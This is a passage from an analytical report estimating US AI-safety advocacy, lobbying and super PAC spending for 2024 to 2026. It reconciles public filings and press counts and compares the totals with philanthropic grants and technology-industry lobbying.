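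The choice of committees matters less than it might seem, because three groups probably account for nearly all of OpenSecrets' $43.3 million total. OpenSecrets counted $23.5 million from Leading the Future's network and $16.6 million from Public First's, and WYSU reported $3.3 million from You Can Push Back in support of Alex Bores. These amounts add up to $43.4 million.

But OpenSecrets and Citation Needed give different totals for Public First itself. Citation Needed had the network at $20.8 million on 9 July, $4.2 million above the OpenSecrets figure that WYSU published five days later. A later count of the same committees shouldn't be lower, but the OpenSecrets figure may date from June. WYSU's article says the New York primary of 23 June took place "on Tuesday", although the station updated the page in July. If the figure is from June, it would leave out some late reports of the network's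 spending on Bores.

Totals for money raised belong in a separate column from money spent. Tech Oversight reported that the 17 committees had raised more than $237 million, over four times what they had spent. Jenkins cited $107 million raised by AI super PACs in August, nearly twice their spending.

Curi's $48 million is $3.6 million higher than Gage's $44.4 million, even though Gage's count ran three weeks longer and included the last weeks of the campaign. Individual donors' gifts to candidates can explain the difference, because Curi's figure includes them and Gage's doesn't. The $2 million that went through Latino Victory Fund could also account for part of it.

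White's $80 million comes from subtracting $170 million of crypto spending from a combined $250 million. That is about $8 million more than Gage's total for both sides. A week of late filings after an election is unlikely to add that much, so the two totals probably include different committees.

### How the yearly tables work

Each cell below gives a low, central and high value in millions of dollars. The last column marks each entry as filed (a government record contains the amount), reported by the group, or inferred (from a rate, a ratio or a comparison with another group).

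The rows keep the same dollar from appearing twice:

- Nonprofit budgets cover everything a group spends, including its federal lobbying.
- The lobbying row covers only groups that have no entry in the budget row.
- State spending covers work that neither a tax return nor a budget inferred from federal lobbying would pick up.
- Independent expenditures count ads by the committee that bought them, so gifts to that committee don't appear anywhere else.
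- Direct donations are gifts to candidates from individuals and from ARI PAC.
- The undisclosed remainder is what Public First Action and Guardrails Alliance spent outside the other rows.

Grants from philanthropic funders don't get a row because the money is already counted in the recipients' outlays as they spend it. One example is the $2.9 million that the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

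The low total is the sum of all the low values, and the high total is the sum of all the high ones. The errors are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low, so the true figure is more likely to be near the centre than at either end. PauseAI US's reported lobbying is missing from all three years.

### 2024

| $ million | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit budgets | 5.7 / 6.5 / 7.9 | 5.7 / 6.5 / 7.9 | 5.7 / 6.5 / 7.9 | 5.0 filed, rest inferred |
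| Lobbying not in those budgets | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.2 | Inferred |
| State spending | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | Inferred |
| Independent expenditures | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inferred: no active super PAC known |
| Direct donations | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | Inferred |
| Undisclosed remainder | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inferred |
| **Total** | **5.8 / 6.9 / 8.3** | **5.8 / 6.9 / 8.3** | **5.8 / 7.0 / 8.5** | |

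This is the firmest of the three annual estimates because $5.0 million, or 72% of the central total, comes from the tax returns of ARI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the Center for AI Policy, whose lobbying implies a budget of $0.7 million to $2.1 million. The central value is $1.1 million because the group relies on its own lobbyists, which suggests a budget toward the lower end. Encode has no usable return for the year, so the low total excludes it. The high total includes $0.8 million for Encode, the top of the range that its 2025 lobbying implies.

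The lobbying row consists of spending by the American Security Fund and ControlAI. The state row allows for one outside lobbying contract for Encode in California and, in the broad scope, up to $200,000 from Economic Security California Action. The $200,000 ceiling is based on TechEquity's reported lobbying a year later, because no figure was available from Economic Security California Action itself.

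ARI PAC raised about $92,000 for the 2024 elections. The donations row is based on the assumption that the PAC gave away between none and all of that. Individuals may also have given to candidates because of AI in 2024, but there is no good way to separate those gifts from the rest.

### 2025

| $ million | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit budgets | 5.3 / 8.6 / 14.5 | 5.3 / 8.6 / 14.5 | 5.3 / 8.6 / 14.5 | Inferred |
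| Lobbying not in those budgets | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | Inferred |
| State spending | 0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0 / 0.4 / 0.7 | Inferred |
| Independent expenditures | 0 | 0 | 0 | Inferred from filed dates |
| Direct donations | 0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.3 / 1.0 | Inferred |
| Undisclosed remainder | 0 | 0 / 0.5 / 2.0 | 0 / 0.5 / 2.0 | Inferred |
| **Total** | **5.4 / 9.1 / 15.2** | **5.4 / 9.7 / 17.6** | **5.4 / 10.0 / 18.5** | |

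The range is much wider for 2025 because every nonprofit budget is an inference. The 2025 tax returns would replace most of this table.

ARI is the largest source of uncertainty. It spent between $0.9 million and $2.1 million on federal lobbying, and lobbying made up 27% to 35% of its spending in 2024, depending on the period used. Dividing the lowest lobbying figure by the highest share gives a budget of $2.6 million, almost exactly what ARI spent in 2024. Dividing the highest figure by the lowest share gives $7.8 million. The central value of $4.0 million assumes lobbying of about $1.2 million and a share of 30%.

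The other budgets in the row are smaller:

| $ million | Low | Central | High | How inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | Half, all, and one and a half times its 2024 spending |
| Center for AI Policy | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Lobbying before it closed |
| Encode | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Federal lobbying |
| Secure AI Project and AI Policy Network | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Encode's range for each |

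Assuming that two groups had the same budget as a third is crude, but leaving them out would be worse because both were active that year.

The state row counts three outside contracts, two in California and one in New York, at $10,000 to $25,000 a quarter. If staff did all the work, the entry should be zero because the groups' budgets already include the cost. The broad scope adds TechEquity and Economic Security California Action, at up to $200,000 each.

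There was almost no election spending. Defending Our Values registered on 25 November 2025, according to Citation Needed, a month before Public First Action's first known gift to the network's super PACs. Public First Action must have spent something on staff and setup, and the $0.5 million for this is a guess. The 2026 table subtracts the same amount from the group's claimed spending.

### 2026

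The nonprofit budgets cover the full calendar year. The Public First network's election filings run to 1 December, and the figures for other super PACs run to 6 November.

| $ million | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit budgets | 5.0 / 9.5 / 16.6 | 5.0 / 9.5 / 16.6 | 5.0 / 9.5 / 16.6 | Inferred |
| Lobbying not in those budgets | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2.0 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2.0 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 2.0 | Inferred |
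| State spending | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1.1 | Under 0.1 filed, rest inferred |
| Independent expenditures | 0 | 28.4 / 29.1 / 29.1 | 44.4 / 46.4 / 46.4 | Filed, except 2.0 reported by the group and up to 0.7 inferred in the middle scope |
| Direct donations | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 1.6 / 4.5 | 0.4 / 3.3 / 9.0 | 0.1 filed, rest inferred |
| Undisclosed remainder | 0 | 7.0 / 34.1 / 36.7 | 7.0 / 39.1 / 46.7 | Reported by the group, less filed amounts; Guardrails Alliance inferred |
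| **Total** | **5.3 / 10.5 / 19.6** | **41.0 / 75.1 / 89.6** | **57.0 / 99.3 / 121.8** | |

**Nonprofit budgets and lobbying.** The central estimate for ARI is $5.0 million, with a range of $2.6 million to $10.0 million. The upper end is higher than in 2025 because it assumes lobbying is only 21% of ARI's budget, which allows for its ads in Massachusetts. The Action Fund's range is unchanged from 2025. The range for Encode, the Secure AI Project and the AI Policy Network is $0.4 million to $1.0 million each, assuming federal lobbying of $50,000 a quarter.

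The lobbying row includes ControlAI's US nonprofit and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, each at $50,000 a quarter, plus the American Security Fund. For the first two groups, the high value estimates their whole budgets, not just their lobbying. Even the high value would be too low if either group ran a large advertising campaign.

**State spending.** The narrow entry starts with the $100,000 to $175,000 that Encode and the Secure AI Project spent on lobbyists in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee between January and March. The high value assumes they spent at the top rate all year. Public First's ads for Marsha Blackburn and Byron Donalds don't appear here because Public First Action paid for them and they are already counted in the undisclosed remainder.

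**Independent expenditures.** The Public First network spent $26.4 million on its own ads, and the gifts to Latino Victory Fund add $2.0 million. Dream NYC adds at most about $0.7 million, because its earlier ceiling of $4 million, based on Fortune's count for the Bores race, included the $3.3 million that You Can Push Back spent there. Citation Needed's lower figure for Jobs and Democracy would leave more for Dream NYC but wouldn't change the two groups' combined total.

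You Can Push Back's known spending also rises to about $4.3 million when Rutinel's primary is included. The broad entry already includes this spending because it uses Gage's total for all safety and populist super PACs. The low value assumes that Gage's total includes the Latino Victory Fund ads, and the other two values assume that it doesn't.

ARI PAC gave $107,000 to candidates and committees by early June. Transformer reported that Rutinel's campaign received more than $250,000 from people working at AI companies, including more than $160,000 from Anthropic employees. These direct donations make up the low value in the middle scope, although some of Rutinel's donors may have had other reasons to support him.

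The central value comes from the $3.6 million difference between Curi's figure and Gage's. The broad scope includes all of it, with $0.3 million assigned to 2025, and the middle scope includes half. The true difference could be larger, since Curi's figure dates from mid-October. If the super PACs had spent only $38 million by then, the other $10 million in Curi's total would be individual gifts and other spending, so $10 million is the high value.

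**Undisclosed remainder.** The central value is $34.1 million, which is Public First Action's claimed spending of $63 million minus $26.4 million of network ads, the $2.0 million for Latino Victory Fund and the $0.5 million assigned to 2025. The high value treats the $63 million as the 501(c)(4)'s spending alone, so it subtracts the group's $24.3 million of transfers instead of the super PACs' ads. It also assumes that the group spent nothing in 2025, so the high values for the two years can't both be right.

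The low value doesn't depend on the $63 million. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported that Public First Action was starting a project with more than $7 million of advertising. The project featured Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. None of the four is among the ten candidates that Transformer lists for Defending Our Values, so the ads were probably issue ads outside the network's FEC totals. An announced campaign is weaker evidence than a filing, but the announcement shows what the money was for.

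The full $15 million would account for a little under half of the central remainder. Transformer reports that Public First also supported Scott Wiener's House campaign through a committee funded by the investor Garry Tan and others. Any gift to that committee would also be in the remainder.

The broad scope adds at most $10 million for Guardrails Alliance, roughly what it had raised beyond the cost of its election ads. The central value includes half of that maximum, or $5 million.

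### Which entries drive the range

Under the middle scope, the high total for 2026 exceeds the low one by $48.6 million. The undisclosed remainder accounts for 61% of that difference and nonprofit budgets for another 24%. Independent expenditures account for just over 1%, although they make up 39% of the central total.

About 35% of the central estimate of $75.1 million comes directly from filings, 48% depends on what Public First Action has reported about itself, and 17% is inferred. Better campaign finance data would therefore do little to narrow the estimate.

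In the narrow scope, by contrast, nonprofit budgets account for 81% of the 2026 range, and ARI's budget alone accounts for more than half. The central total rises from $6.9 million in 2024 to $10.5 million in 2026, but the low values show no growth. The increase is uncertain because the 2024 figure comes mostly from tax returns and the 2026 figure mostly from ratios.

The choice of scope affects the total more than any of these entries does. It changes the central total for 2026 from $10.5 million to $75.1 million or $99.3 million, but makes almost no difference for 2024.

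### Changing the two largest assumptions

The middle total for 2026 depends most on Public First Action's spending claim and on the method used to estimate nonprofit budgets from lobbying reports. The table shows how the total changes when these two inputs vary and every other entry stays at its central value.

| Public First Action's spending | Low nonprofit budgets | Central budgets | High budgets |
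|---|---|---|---|
| Only the $7 million of announced ads counts outside election spending | $43.5 million | $48.0 million | $55.1 million |
| The network spent $55 million | $62.6 million | $67.1 million | $74.2 million |
| The network spent $63 million | $70.6 million | $75.1 million | $82.2 million |
| The 501(c)(4) alone spent $63 million | $73.2 million | $77.7 million | $84.8 million |

Rejecting the claim lowers the central total by $27.1 million. No plausible change to the nonprofit budgets would move the total nearly as much. But even the smallest total in the table is more than four times the narrow scope's central estimate, because the network's filed election spending doesn't depend on the claim.

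Undisclosed transfers could also cause double counting. Brad Carson runs both ARI and Public First Action, and Public First Action could have given money to ARI. If it paid for ARI's whole central budget of $5 million, the middle total would count that money twice and should fall to $70.1 million. Public First Action would have to name such a grant in its 2026 tax return.

The possible error is larger in the broad scope, which includes more groups that Public First Action could have funded. If Public First Action had paid for every ad by the super PACs outside its network, its $63 million would already include about $18 million of ads that the table also counts as independent expenditures. The central broad total would then drop from $99.3 million to about $81 million. Public First Action can't have paid for all of those ads, because Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back. The super PACs' donor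 lists would show how much overlap there is, and the reports due on 3 December should cover most of the money they received before the election.

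## How the total compares with AI safety grants and industry spending

Coefficient Giving published about $400 million of AI safety grants for 2025. Advocacy and political spending outside grant databases, using the middle scope, was about $9.7 million that year, or about 2.4% of that amount. Both the spending and the grants were much larger in 2026.

### How much the missing money adds

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million and Macroscopic Ventures about $30 million. Four smaller funders bring the total to around $550 million. For 2026, the expected total is about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the new OpenAI Foundation.

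| Year | Philanthropic grants | Advocacy and political spending, middle scope | What it adds to the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Perhaps $100–300 million | $6.9 million | 2–7% |
| 2025 | About $550 million | $9.7 million (range 5.4–17.6) | 2% (range 1–3%) |
| 2026 | About $1.8 billion, expected | $75.1 million (range 41.0–89.6) | 4% (range 2–5%) |

The 2024 grant total is an assumption, because no comparable count exists for that year. It was probably well below the 2025 total, since Longview's giving more than doubled from 2024 to 2025.

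The other percentages are rough too. Coefficient Giving doesn't publish all its grants, some money appears twice because one funder gave through another, and the 2026 total is a forecast. Many grants cover several years, while the advocacy figures count money in the year a group spent it.

Some of the advocacy money is already in the grant totals. The clearest case is Coefficient Giving's $3 million grant to ARI in 2024. Adding grants to advocacy spending for 2024 and 2025 would count that $3 million twice unless it is subtracted from the $16.6 million of advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supported the Center for AI Policy, so part of that group's budget may be in the fund's grant lists. The super PACs' ads aren't counted twice, because charities can't pay for them.

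### Groups that work on present harms

People sometimes use grant totals to compare two causes, preventing an AI catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI already causes. Adding the missing political money to only the first total would make the comparison less fair, because groups working on the second cause also lobby and campaign. QuitGPT opposes Leading the Future over mass surveillance, the replacement of workers and legal immunity for AI companies, and asks politicians to refuse the super PAC's money. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) lists jobs, children's safety, the environment and civil rights as the issues at stake.

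The broad scope gives a first idea of how large the second correction might be. It exceeds the middle scope by $24.2 million in 2026, mostly because of Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and other super PACs. But that difference includes $4.3 million from You Can Push Back, an ally of Public First, and almost nothing from unions, consumer groups or civil rights organisations. The middle scope isn't purely about catastrophe either, since Public First Action also campaigns on child safety and jobs. A proper comparison would need the tax returns and lobbying reports of the groups that work on present harms, and would use the same test to decide which spending concerns AI.

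### What Leading the Future raised and spent

Leading the Future is easier to measure than Public First because most of its known money went through super PACs. According to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), the committee took in $50.31 million from August to December 2025, paid out $11.04 million and had $39.27 million left.

Most of those payments stayed within the network. Transformer lists $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, the two party affiliates, on 15 December. Including the affiliates, the network had raised $50.8 million and held $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). It had therefore spent only about $1.2 million by the end of the year.

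The group announced much larger numbers. According to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news outlet, the group said that the super PACs and affiliated nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The super PACs had spent almost none of the other $55 million, so either the nonprofits spent the rest within five months or the organizations hadn't yet received much of it.

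Pledges are the more likely explanation for the gap. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave a second $25 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. That and the second $25 million that Greg Brockman later withdrew would account for nearly all the gap.

Citation Needed lists $80.8 million in total receipts for the network, which is probably $5 million too high. It credits Think Big with $5.5 million, but Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows only $500,000 from outside the network, given by the investor Ronald Conway. The other $5 million appears to be a transfer within the network. Excluding it, donors gave the super PACs about $76 million. Almost all of that had arrived by the end of March, and Hashim and Irwin reported that the main committee received no donations between July and September.

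| Date | Raised | Spent outside the network | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $50.8 million | $1.2 million | $49.6 million |
| October 2026 | About $76 million | About $42 million | $34 million |
| After the election | About $76 million | About $56 million | Just over $20 million |

The October cash figure comes from Sledge's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised. The final cash figure comes from Stan. Spending in the last two rows is receipts minus cash.

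By Citation Needed's count, $37.3 million of the $56 million went to independent expenditures. Think Big spent $18.5 million of that, American Mission $16.3 million, and Building the Future, a committee created late in the campaign to support data centres, $2.5 million. The other roughly $19 million presumably went to staff, consultants, the network's nonprofit and state politics. For example, Michigan Public reported that Leading the Future had funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

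Gage's count for the Tech Right, $27.9 million on 6 November, now looks too low. CNBC reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million by the end of June, and Stan put its general election spending at about $10 million. Together, those two amounts exceed Gage's figure. The higher total would also explain why White's count for both sides was about $8 million above Gage's.

### Technology companies' federal lobbying

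Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts $41.8 million in federal lobbying by 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations. The period is given as April to June in the subheading but January to June in the text.

The text is right and the subheading is wrong. The amounts the text gives for individual companies and trade groups in April to June add up to about $21.5 million, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already reported $20 million for January to March. A reader who relied on the subheading would overestimate the industry's rate of spending by a factor of two.

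Safety nonprofits spent roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million on federal lobbying in the same six months. This range is based on two-thirds of the estimate for January to September, with an allowance for the groups that estimate omits. The companies spent 23 to 48 times as much.

The ratio exaggerates the companies' advantage on AI safety because they also lobby on other issues. Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Issue One describes Meta's attempt to win legal immunity in a bill on children's online safety, an issue that has little to do with frontier AI rules.

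OpenAI and Nvidia alone spent $2.45 million between April and June, about three to six times what the safety nonprofits spent in a quarter.

Issue One's total also includes Anthropic, which spent a record $1.97 million on lobbying from April to June, about as much as all the safety nonprofits spent in nine months. Some of that lobbying may have supported the same bills as the nonprofits did, so it would be a mistake to count all of it as opposition to safety rules.

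*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), has the newest figures. It puts lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23% from the second. That implies $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted fees to outside lobbying firms twice. Spending probably rose, but the $7.5 million figure may be too high.

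### Outspent, or well funded?

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". In July, Axios described AI safety groups as "far behind industry fundraising".

Others see the safety side as a well-funded lobby too. Campaign Legal Center treats Anthropic's gifts as part of the AI industry's attempt to buy influence. By October, Hashim and Irwin were calling the AI safety PACs "a major funding force" and describing Leading the Future as "in dire straits".

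| Measure | Safety side | Industry side | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | $0.9–1.8 million | $41.8 million, all issues | Industry, by at least 23 to 1 |
| Raised by the main network's super PACs | $29.7 million | About $76 million | Industry, by 2.6 to 1 |
| Raised by the main network, nonprofits included, as announced | About $100 million by July | More than $140 million by April | Industry, by 1.4 to 1 |
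| Election ads by the main network | $26.4 million | $37.3 million | Industry, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Election ads, with populist super PACs included | $44.4 million | $37.3 million | Safety, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Ads for or against Alex Bores | About $19 million | About $8.2 million | Safety, by 2.3 to 1 |

Steinhauser was nearly right about lobbying but wrong about elections. Safety super PACs outspent Leading the Future in the year's most expensive AI-related election race, and also nationally if the count includes populist groups such as Guardrails Alliance.

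Axios was right about the super PACs. At the end of June, Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank and Public First's three committees had about $2.1 million. But those balances don't include whatever Public First Action still had of the $80 million it said it had raised.

Counts of corporate giving have a similar gap. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* attributes $60 million of election money to large technology and AI companies. Of that, $50.1 million went to Leading the Future and $6 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Anthropic's $40 million can't be in that total, because it went to a 501(c)(4). The $50.1 million appears to include the $50 million that Andreessen and Horowitz gave, which Transformer lists as gifts from individuals.

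The Leading the Future network had $34 million in cash and could have bought far more ads than it did, so the description of it as "in dire straits" fits its fundraising better than its overall finances.

The claim that the AI safety lobby is well funded depends almost entirely on Public First. Under the narrow scope, which excludes that network, the central total for 2026 is $10.5 million, less than Meta spent on federal lobbying between April and September.

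Whether industry outspent the safety side depends on a judgement about how much of technology companies' lobbying concerned AI. Leading the Future's super PACs spent about $55 million in 2026, some $20 million less than the safety side's central total of $75.1 million. At their first-half rate, technology companies would spend about $84 million on lobbying over the full year. Industry would be ahead if at least a quarter of that lobbying was about AI rules.

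Industry would also be ahead if its nonprofits spent more than $20 million, which is possible. Subtracting the super PACs' $76 million and Brockman's withdrawn $25 million from the $140 million that Axios reported leaves about $39 million, but no public filing shows that the nonprofits received that much, let alone spent it. Meta had also planned to put $65 million into super PACs for state races. Industry probably spent more in 2026, though by a much smaller ratio than in lobbying alone.

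### The argument that donors neglected advocacy

A year earlier, some advocates were complaining about their own side's donors. The Center for AI Policy started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. In 2025, its executive director, Green-Lowe, published an appeal saying that the center's traditional donors had turned it down and that it would have to close unless it raised more money within 30 days. It closed that year.

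The appeal opened a planned series of six posts, most of them meant to persuade people worried about AI to spend more on advocacy and less on research. The argument that Green-Lowe and like-minded advocates made runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies can ignore safety research if using it would slow them down, so some safety measures need the force of law.
2. Congress is the best target because it can override the largest companies and the states, and it rarely repeals its own laws.
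3. Research doesn't reach Congress by itself. Green-Lowe met many staffers who had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic risk.
4. Donors still paid for three to five researchers for every advocate in AI governance, and gave advocacy less than 3% of AI safety funding, by advocates' estimates.
5. The next dollar would therefore do more good in advocacy.

Green-Lowe's best example is the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. The center was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Green-Lowe argued that Congress takes such silence as a sign that experts don't think a risk is important.

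The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a 3% share could be too low but could also be about right if there were few good advocacy groups to fund. The dispute therefore depended partly on how good the Center for AI Policy was.

The center's record is hard to judge. With about six full-time staff on average, it held 406 meetings in Congress and wrote a model law that would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block their release. The meetings are better evidence of effort than of influence. Green-Lowe also said that three congressional offices had accepted the center's edits to their bills, which would be better evidence of influence, but wouldn't name the offices. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation.

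Funders had several reasons for caution. A clumsy advocate can use up the little time that congressional staff have for AI, leaving less for a better one. Failed advocacy can also make an issue partisan or lock in a bad law, whereas failed research usually wastes only money. The center also hired too quickly, put some people in the wrong jobs and lost two founding members early.

Advocates replied that AI would become a partisan issue regardless of what they did, and that a good meeting makes a staffer more willing to take the next one. The argument about partisanship looks stronger after the 2026 campaign. But it is a reason to fund careful advocates, which most funders said they were open to, and doesn't show that funders should have saved the center. At least one former employee came to blame the center's own mistakes for more of its failure than they had at first.

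Legal limits on grants to 501(c)(4)s were another obstacle, though probably not the main one. Several charities that campaign on AI risk were also short of funds, even though they can accept foundation money, which suggests many funders were wary of advocacy itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was one exception, backing the center more than once.

### Whether 2026 overtook the argument

It partly did, measured in dollars. The central estimate of spending in the middle scope rose nearly eightfold between 2025 and 2026, so people worried about AI are not leaving politics to the industry now.

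However, most of the growth went to a different kind of work. Public First spent its money on election ads, issue campaigns and public education, while the center's staff had met congressional aides and drafted legislation. Federal lobbying by safety nonprofits shows no comparable rise. They spent about $1.8 million to $3.0 million on it in 2025 and about $1.3 million to $2.2 million in the first nine months of 2026. The 2026 estimates are mostly based on the assumption that groups kept lobbying at their earlier rates, so later filings could still show an increase.

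Most of the money also came from different sources, namely Anthropic and undisclosed donors. The record contains no evidence that the philanthropic funders Green-Lowe criticised changed their minds. Grants expected in 2026 were still about 24 times the central estimate for advocacy and political spending.

Spending on one race shows how much the scale has changed. Jobs and Democracy spent $15.0 million supporting Bores in a primary he lost, enough to cover the Center for AI Policy's estimated 2024 budget for more than 13 years. This weakens the claim that the movement couldn't find money for politics, though the center might not have used the money better, and the same donors might not have given it to the center. The harder question is which political work deserves funding. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was recruiting for US AI policy jobs in Washington in the summer of 2026, so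 its next grants may show whether it has changed its view on that question.
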